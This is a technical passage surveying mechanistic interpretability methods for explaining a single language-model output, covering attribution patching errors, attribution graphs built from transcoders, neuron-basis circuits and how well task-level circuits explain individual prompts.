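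Attribution patching scores add up within a layer, so the scores of an attention block's heads sum to the block's score. Nanda points out that this fails across layers, because a later head's activation already includes the effects of earlier ones. Even within a layer, the scores add up only because the method treats the model as linear. The true effect of patching two heads together includes an interaction term, and n components have about n²/2 pairs to measure.

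### One prompt is harder than an average

A gradient error that would average out over many prompt pairs can seriously distort the explanation of a single output. Suppose a component directly adds 3.0 to the lead of "Paris" and indirectly subtracts 2.7, for a true effect of 0.3. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect part by 10 percent, the score is 3.0 − 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues found that such near-cancellations depend heavily on the particular pair of prompts, so they matter less over many pairs.

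If the errors in attribution scores are independent across prompts and typically as large as the effect itself, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the typical error to a tenth of the effect. This averaging isn't possible when explaining a single output, so the typical error remains as large as the effect.

An average over prompts can hide what happened on the prompt in question. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small across name-completion prompts. A connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean. Gradient estimates of the same effects varied less in absolute terms, but their means were so much smaller that the variation often exceeded the mean. The variation in exact effects is a real difference between prompts, and an explanation of one output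 has to account for it.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's attribution score is often wrong in the same direction on prompt after prompt, so averaging over prompts does not remove all the error. On a single prompt, many components' errors also share a sign, so exact patches on a small sample of components can be used to correct the scores of the rest. In three layers of Gemma-2-9B, 256 exact patches per layer reduced the total error to between 0.7 and 1.2 percent of the total effect. That was 17 to 26 percent less error than when the same computing time was used only to patch the highest-scoring neurons. The sample has to be representative, because correcting the other neurons by the typical error of the highest-scoring ones usually made the estimates worse.

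### How close do the scores come to real patches?

Zhang and Wang (2026) make the most direct comparison in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They measured the average error in the attribution scores of the five components with the largest true effects on each task, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They ran integrated gradients only on the smaller models, with ten points along each path.

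| Task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 15–22% (5 models) | 3–17% (4 models) |
| Choosing a later year | 7–44% (4 models) | 25–33% (2 models) |
| Completing a fact | 42–69% (5 models) | 32–64% (3 models) |

Errors this large on factual prompts make attribution scores less trustworthy for questions like why a model answered "Paris". But the test may have been unusually hard. For facts and years, Zhang and Wang replaced a word with a random token, which changes the activations more abruptly than swapping one landmark for another. They also measured the log-probability of the right answer, which is less linear than the logit difference.

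Attribution scores often ranked components more accurately than they estimated the sizes of their effects. On the name task in GPT-2, the scores recovered 95 percent of the 20 most important heads. But attribution patching underestimated the effect of one head that detects repeated names by a factor of 4.4. That head ranked 7th by real patching and 27th by score, so a researcher who tested only the 20 highest-scoring heads would have missed it.

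Attribution scores seem able to approximate patching even in large models. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between the scores and the effects of real patches, and the two methods' lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 95 percent. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, probably because many heads had such small effects that small errors changed their order. Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 in one robot-control model and 0.09 in another. That comparison covered layers, and Nanda had warned that the approximation works for small activations, such as a head's output, but works badly for large ones, such as the residual stream.

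In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored the connections in a model, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, and replaced the rest with their values from another prompt. They measured how far the resulting logit difference was from the full model's, over a range of circuit sizes. A perfect match scores 0, and random connections scored about 0.7. A version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients did best on average, with scores between 0.00 and 0.22. Ordinary attribution patching was close behind when it used the same kind of replacement values.

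Surprisingly, exact patching did not always score best. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the integrated-gradients version (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time poorly predicts the effect of changing many together. The benchmark therefore supports using attribution scores to find a group of connections that matters across a task, but it does not show that a connection's score on one prompt matches its effect on that prompt.

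### When a score needs checking

A direct logit attribution score alone can establish exactly how much a head's own output contributed to the lead of one answer over another, with the final rescaling held fixed. For example, the head might account for 1.5 of the 2.0 logit lead of "Paris" over "Rome". Integrated gradients can similarly divide up an output relative to a stated baseline. Neither score shows what the model would have answered without the component.

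Attribution patching can help shortlist components for testing. Kramár and colleagues recommend sorting components by score and then patching from the top down, which reveals any whose scores were too high. Anyone who claims that a particular head made the model answer "Paris" rather than "Rome" should patch that head, since this takes only one more run. A claim about the joint effect of several heads requires patching them together.

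Zhang and Wang offer a way to flag unreliable scores for components further down the list. It estimates how much the gradient changes along the patch and divides the resulting correction by the score. In the Eiffel Tower example, this ratio is 0.9/3.6 = 0.25, just below their suggested threshold of 0.3. The GPT-2 head that ranked 27th had a ratio of 1.32. In tests on Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89 percent of the scores that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and most of those were false alarms.

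A low score is weak evidence that a component played no part. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effects that the scores might have missed. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable where components compensate for one another.

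## What does an attribution graph of one prompt establish?

An attribution score estimates how much a component contributed to an output, but not what the component represents or which other components it acted through. Researchers draw attribution graphs to show both for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the two-path account of 36 plus 59. Its graphs are far easier to read than a list of activations, but they describe a substitute for the language model, so what they establish depends on how researchers build that substitute.

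### Building a readable substitute

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with units that tend to be easier to name. They train a transcoder, a network that receives the same input as an MLP block and learns to produce the same output. The transcoder's units, called features, far outnumber the block's neurons, and training penalises it for activating many of them at once. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

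The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token. Its normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs is still about 22 percent.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP block. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top next token matched the original's on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a replacement that often predicts a different token can't explain the original's individual outputs.

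Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model to each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer and token position, and add that error back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors, at their values from this run. The outputs of the resulting local replacement model match the original's exactly. The method guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

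With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ of d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s on this prompt, d_s(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector that t uses to read from the residual stream. The matrix J(ℓ) maps the written vector to the position and layer of t, along the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed patterns. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t.

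Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them is 2.0. A "state" feature contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and an error term contributes 0.4, which brings the total input to the "Texas" feature to 3.0. The "Dallas" edge accounts for two thirds of that input. But if the "Texas" feature activates only above 1.2, removing "Dallas" would leave an input of 1.0 and eliminate the whole activation.

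The complete graph has nodes for tokens, active features, error terms and likely outputs, and it can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of this influence, typically a tenth of the total. The calculation ignores whether an edge is positive or negative, so two strong paths that cancel each other can both remain in the pruned graph.

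Hundreds of nodes may remain. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. They then group features with similar roles on this prompt into "supernodes", mostly by hand. For example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can form one group if all that matters is that the word starts with a D.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

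Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both the Texas features and the capital-name features activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the answer does not depend on a single chain.

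This graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at "Austin". It is a hypothesis about Haiku itself, but specific enough to test. If Haiku uses an intermediate representation of Texas, replacing it with a representation of another state should change the capital that Haiku outputs.

To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

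Other interventions separated the two routes. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

The swap supports the claim that Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because it represented Texas rather than California. It does not show how much the shortcut contributed, or whether Haiku would still have answered "Austin" without the Texas features. In the suppression experiments, Lindsey and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their normal values, which is a stronger change than removing them. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output meaningfully, and suspect this is because their features capture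 only part of each mechanism.

Some of the confirmations are also less informative than they look. To avoid counting a feature's effect twice, the researchers compute the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. A direct effect on another feature within that range has to agree with the graph, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. This procedure may therefore partly guarantee that the Texas features weaken when the Dallas features are suppressed. It does not guarantee the change in Haiku's answer, and Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as their most important evidence.

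The experiments also allowed some flexibility. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. But Lindsey and colleagues chose the feature labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not regroup the features to fit the results.

### What the graph leaves out

The method succeeded on a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, including the one about Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways it can fail.

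An attribution graph takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B". According to the graph, a feature that responds to text following "(b)" promoted that letter. This doesn't explain why the model chose B rather than C, because the selection happened through attention. The researchers then found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial. But the researchers could only conjecture how those features directed attention to the right option.

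The same problem affects simple copying. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, a model can complete "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that induction heads found it by matching the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions too, so those experiments cannot reveal effects that depend on the patterns changing.

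Error terms leave a different gap, because they affect later nodes but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one representative graph for the research model, features accounted for about 80 percent of the input to important nodes, and error terms supplied the rest. Safety investigators would want to explain responses to unusual prompts, and the gap was much larger for one of these, a request in scrambled spelling and capitals for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

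The graph also omits inactive features by default, even when their inactivity helps cause the output. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features, which promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people that suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. Without such a comparison, it would be hard to search the tens of millions of inactive features for the ones that matter.

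A clear label can be wrong or too broad. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from ordinary text examples, they mistook some "6 plus 9" features for features that represent any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake by testing every pair of two-digit numbers, but nobody can list every possible input for a concept such as "harmful request". They also tried 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all 12. A box labelled "say during" would therefore stand for different features on different prompts.

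### Same outputs, different steps

A replacement model can reproduce every output and still compute them differently. Suppose that two values, Dallas and Texas, are each 1 on all the test prompts that mention Dallas and 0 on all the others. In both models, Dallas activates Texas, but they calculate the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" in different ways:

| Situation | Original: 2 × Texas | Substitute: Dallas + Texas |
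|---|---|---|
| The prompt mentions Dallas | 2 | 2 |
| The prompt does not mention Dallas | 0 | 0 |
| The prompt mentions Dallas, but a researcher sets Texas to 0 | 0 | 1 |

No test prompt distinguishes the two models. Setting Dallas to 0 wouldn't distinguish them either, because Texas would also fall to 0 and both leads would disappear. Only an intervention on the intermediate step shows that the substitute contains a shortcut that the original lacks. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the two models to match under such interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

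Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where their method may be unfaithful. They traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with single-layer transcoders and found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Copenhagen and Denmark features activated each other as the computation went on. Their cross-layer transcoder compressed this repetition into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model also builds up the answer gradually, the graph omits the steps where an intervention could interrupt that process.

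They also measured faithfulness in the research model over 20 prompts, switching off each feature in the graph and recording the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a tougher test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the responses. A claim about two neighbouring steps is therefore more trustworthy than one about a long chain.

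In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that an attribution graph directly explains only the substitute model, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. They compare this to biologists studying one organism because it is convenient and applying their conclusions to another.

However, Šekrst and Geld accept that the Dallas experiment partly answers the objection. The features come from the transcoder, but Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented Haiku's computation, its predictions about Haiku would tend to fail. They conclude that interventions reduce the problem without removing it, because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder. The experiment shows that a change along the transcoder's "Texas" direction affects Haiku in the expected way,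 but not that Haiku's own computation divides into the same units.

### Building graphs from neurons

Researchers can trace the model's own neurons instead of using a trained substitute. This removes the transcoder's error terms and the need to train one, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 data-centre chip for a model with 9 billion parameters.

Researchers had largely given up on neurons because they believed neurons were too hard to interpret. They also believed a circuit of neurons would need many more units than a circuit of learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons wrongly used the vector that comes out of an MLP block instead of the neurons, which are the values inside it. Using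 the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with learned features.

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right form when the researchers set the other neurons in the original model to their average values. On questions like the Dallas one, they also found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and manipulating these groups changed the answer.

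The verb result is an average over prompts, so it doesn't establish what caused any one verb. The attribution method also holds attention patterns fixed while it calculates scores, so neuron graphs may still not show why a head attended to a particular word, even though they don't use a transcoder.

Many learned features may each be nearly equivalent to a single neuron. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features that read and write along nearly the same directions as a single neuron. For all but one of the transcoders, such features made up at least 40 percent of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

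The remaining features varied more across transcoders trained from different random starts, and they poorly matched how the real MLP responds to small changes in its input. But some of them represent concepts that single neurons do not. In a test on two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never did. A feature for a rare phrase may help describe what a prompt contains, even if it isn't a unit of the model's computation.

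Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a related warning about sparse autoencoders, which learn features from activations in a similar way. When researchers kept an autoencoder's directions from moving far from their random starting values, it scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common evaluations. Passing readability tests therefore doesn't show that the model uses a feature. For the strongest claims, Shi and colleagues require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

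The case for neurons attracted wide attention in October 2026, when the AI company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*. Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. When a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, he took it as a sign that the network was storing the feature there. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He argues that neurons that seem to mix concepts have usually grown from one concept into related ones, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

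In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job in each direction of activation, positive or negative. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. An earlier OpenAI project, which he started, found good descriptions for under 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the Qwen percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

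A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. A language model given a written description of a neuron could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than if they had been similar. The small average increase in loss suggests that a graph can usually leave out most neurons, but weak activations could still have decided a particular output when two words were almost equally likely.

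*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows why a neuron's label should describe its effect on the output as well as when it activates. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so a neuron graph of a factual answer may contain many readable contributors, none of which is necessary by itself.

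Critics doubt that this makes models much easier to explain. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to companies' unpublished designs. The writer also notes that a central purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. High scores on ordinary text are weak evidence that a method can do this.

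### Pruning and labelling

Whatever its units, a graph still depends on choices about what to remove and how to describe the rest. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned a single attribution run from a small model with three different settings:

| Pruning | Edges kept | Share of influence on the output kept |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest | 625 | 78% |
| Medium | 6,917 | 88% |
| Lightest | 25,478 | 93% |

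All three graphs describe the same answer to the same prompt, so an edge may be missing from the smallest graph only because its influence fell below the cutoff.

Parekh proposes trusting the edges that survive every setting. In this example 625 edges do, so the "consensus" graph is just the most heavily pruned one. In a causal check over 20 prompts, restoring activations at places in the consensus graph recovered more of the right answer's logit than restoring them at similar places outside it. But the check tested places in the model rather than the connections between them, and Parekh notes that stability measures agreement between settings, not causal correctness. All the runs also used the same transcoder. Many features change when researchers retrain a transcoder, so stable pruning does not mean that a new transcoder would give the same graph.

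Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe the features and sort them into groups for between 5 and 60 cents per graph. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the other three cases it missed relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

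The researchers already knew which step to look for in those questions. In a more open search, they annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model select 10 for review, and found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about a highway following "the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The features suggest that the model was already predicting a river, but Patel and colleagues did not report an intervention that tested this. On arithmetic, their labels were too coarse to capture the steps that earlier work had found.

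*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Transluce's automated system for labeling neurons by their causes and effects, rather than only by the texts that activate them. The system estimates which input words drive each neuron and which possible outputs the neuron promotes, then groups neurons with similar profiles. A label's score is how well another language model can use it to predict those profiles. On eight groups from questions about state capitals, human and automatic labels were about equally good at predicting which input words mattered, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. Automatic labels were better at predicting effects on the output, at 0.81 compared with 0.65 for human labels.

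Some labels score lower than these averages. For the group that promotes "Austin", the automatic label's correlation with the input profile was only 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human label. The profiles are gradient estimates, so even a perfect score would mean only that the label describes those estimates accurately. Establishing that the group helped produce "Austin" on this prompt still requires changing the group in the original model and seeing what the model answers.

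## Does a circuit found across many prompts explain a single answer?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but most published circuits describe a task. To find these circuits, researchers measure how much each part of the model matters on average across many similar prompts, and keep the parts that matter most. Showing that such a circuit produced a particular answer takes separate evidence, because an average can be accurate without matching any of the prompts behind it.

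### From many prompts to one circuit

The standard example is a circuit for the name-completion task from earlier sections, formally called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the repeated name's, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of sentences.

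Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the answer. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence that contained three unrelated names, then averaged the change in logit difference over many sentences. They kept the heads with large effects and looked for earlier heads that influenced those.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has already appeared. "S-inhibition" heads use this signal to turn attention away from "John". "Name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other classes include the backup heads and some "negative" name movers, which make the right name less likely.

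These results are averages across many sentences. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, so in some sentences they may have attended mostly to other words. In about 700 of the 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and a circuit for picking the right name doesn't by itself explain those answers.

Newer methods automate the search. They usually score the connections between components, called edges, and keep the ones with the largest scores:

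score of an edge = average over all prompts of (lead of the right answer − lead after corrupting the edge)

Corrupting an edge means replacing what it carries with what it would carry on an altered prompt. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts. On 50 of them, edge A adds 3 to the lead and edge B adds nothing, and on the other 50 their effects are reversed. Both edges score 1.5 on average, so the circuit includes both and works on every prompt, although each answer depended on only one of them. Edge C adds 3 on just two prompts, so it averages 0.06 and the method will probably drop it, even though it strongly affected those two answers.

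### Searching for the circuit behind one prompt

An alternative is to run the same search on a single prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) did this in the original model rather than a replacement model. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the task circuit recovered roughly 65 percent of the model's overall performance on the name-completion dataset. Circuits found from one prompt at a time recovered, on average, less than 50 percent of the model's performance on that same prompt.

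Wu and Barez blame their search method for the surprising result that circuits tailored to single prompts did worse than the task circuit. They estimated edge scores with integrated gradients, and errors that would average out over a dataset can give an unimportant edge a high score on one prompt. Scoring edges one at a time also ignores how they work together. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the task circuit better explains any particular answer, especially since the 65 percent figure is for the dataset as a whole.

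Measuring success on a single prompt turned out to be a problem too. The usual score has the same form as the recovery score for patching:

old score = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Wu and Barez replaced it with a score that treats overshooting and undershooting alike and always lies between 0 and 1:

new score = 1 − the smaller of 1 and |full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted|

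They illustrate the difference with three marketing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The corrupted prompt kept the options but replaced the question with a request to pick the most likely answer.

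| Question and circuit size | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, 5,000 edges | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Query 2, 250,000 edges | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Query 3, 5,000 edges | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

For Query 1, the rounded entries give

old score = (0.10 − (−0.16)) / (−0.04 − (−0.16)) = 0.26 / 0.12 = 2.17

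which differs from the table's 2.15 only through rounding. A score above 2 looks like more than full recovery. But the full model leaned slightly against the right option and the circuit leaned towards it, so the circuit got the direction wrong. The new score catches this:

|−0.04 − 0.10| / 0.12 = 0.14 / 0.12 = 1.17, so the new score is 1 − 1 = 0

The old score fails here mainly because its denominator is so small, a weakness it shares with the patching score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced extreme scores on single sentences to the same cause. On one sentence, the error as a share of the model's own effect was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when more edges were allowed. The new score reduces this problem but still depends on the denominator. A circuit that misses the full model by 0.06 would score 0.50 on Query 1 and 0.86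 on Query 3.

To find better circuits, Wu and Barez wrote nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit for each of the ten versions, and kept the one that scored best on the original. With 5,000 edges, 1.3 percent of the total, these circuits recovered on average about 60 percent of the model's performance on an MMLU question. The ordinary single-prompt search needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

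Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that is then reported inflates the result, but luck can't explain all of it. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The score also predicted a result that wasn't part of the search. In GPT-2 small, switching off gender-related features found using the best circuit for a prompt reduced gender bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit.

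Query circuits only partly match the task circuit. On the name-completion task, 30 to 50 percent of a query circuit's edges also appeared in the task circuit. For one randomly chosen prompt, seven circuits of about 500 edges each were compared: the task circuit, the prompt's own circuit and the circuits from five paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. If someone cited the whole task circuit to explain that answer, their claim would be best supported for those 66 edges.

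### One task, several mechanisms

Several papers from 2026 suggest that the mismatch between a circuit found across many prompts and the model's behavior on a single prompt is often more than noise, because prompts in the same task don't all use the same mechanism.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for the name-completion task one prompt at a time. They looked for what made an attention head attend to a particular token, a cause that attribution graphs leave out. They split the head's input into small signals from earlier components and removed the most influential ones until the attention weight fell below a threshold.

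In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that corresponded to the template's wording instead.

The same name mover head appeared in both GPT-2 groups but received very different signals. When the right name came second, four other heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover's attention depended on that mark. When the right name came first, the head's attention depended on vaguer cues about sentence structure. "A name mover copied the name" is a fair description of both cases, but the reason it picked that name differs. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and in GPT-2 small only 63 percent of them passed a test for fitting better than chance. The removals also establish only what caused the name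 mover's attention, which is an intermediate step toward the output word.

Wu and colleagues found a similar split with a gradient-based method. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another, which should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found.

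A good score for the task circuit may not reveal any of this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks. One was addition, and the other asked which object was in a given box after a list of objects and boxes. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them on new prompts, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model:

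| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture of tasks did well on both, although neither of the separate circuits worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 percent appeared in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, and 55 percent only in the boxes circuit. If someone used the mixed circuit to explain a single sum, most of the edges in the explanation would be ones that the search on addition had not selected.

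Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Position alone could make a large difference: in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

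They suggest sorting the prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. This mostly separated the variants in the 7 clearest pairs, but in the others it wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

### Whole components or single neurons?

How much circuits vary also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks and five models. Each circuit contained the top 10 percent of parts by attribution score. They checked whether the same parts recurred across examples, and whether removing a task's circuit hurt performance on that task more than removing the circuits of other tasks.

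| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples (median) | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of whole components are stable, but largely because the same MLP blocks matter across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Such a block may well be necessary for an answer, but identifying it does little to explain why the model gave that answer rather than another. Neuron circuits are much more specific to a task, but a neuron that mattered on one example usually can't be assumed to matter on the next.

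The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. Two methods produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under one of the methods, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap can also be an artefact of the search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and the model had to continue with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three separate samples from each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control.

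Most of the variation between the circuits came from the search used to find them, even though their edges made them look specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an overlap of 0.385, only slightly more than the 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the edges did by adding those found in only one condition to the core shared by all five. This improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 percent as much as on the condition the edges came from. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit.

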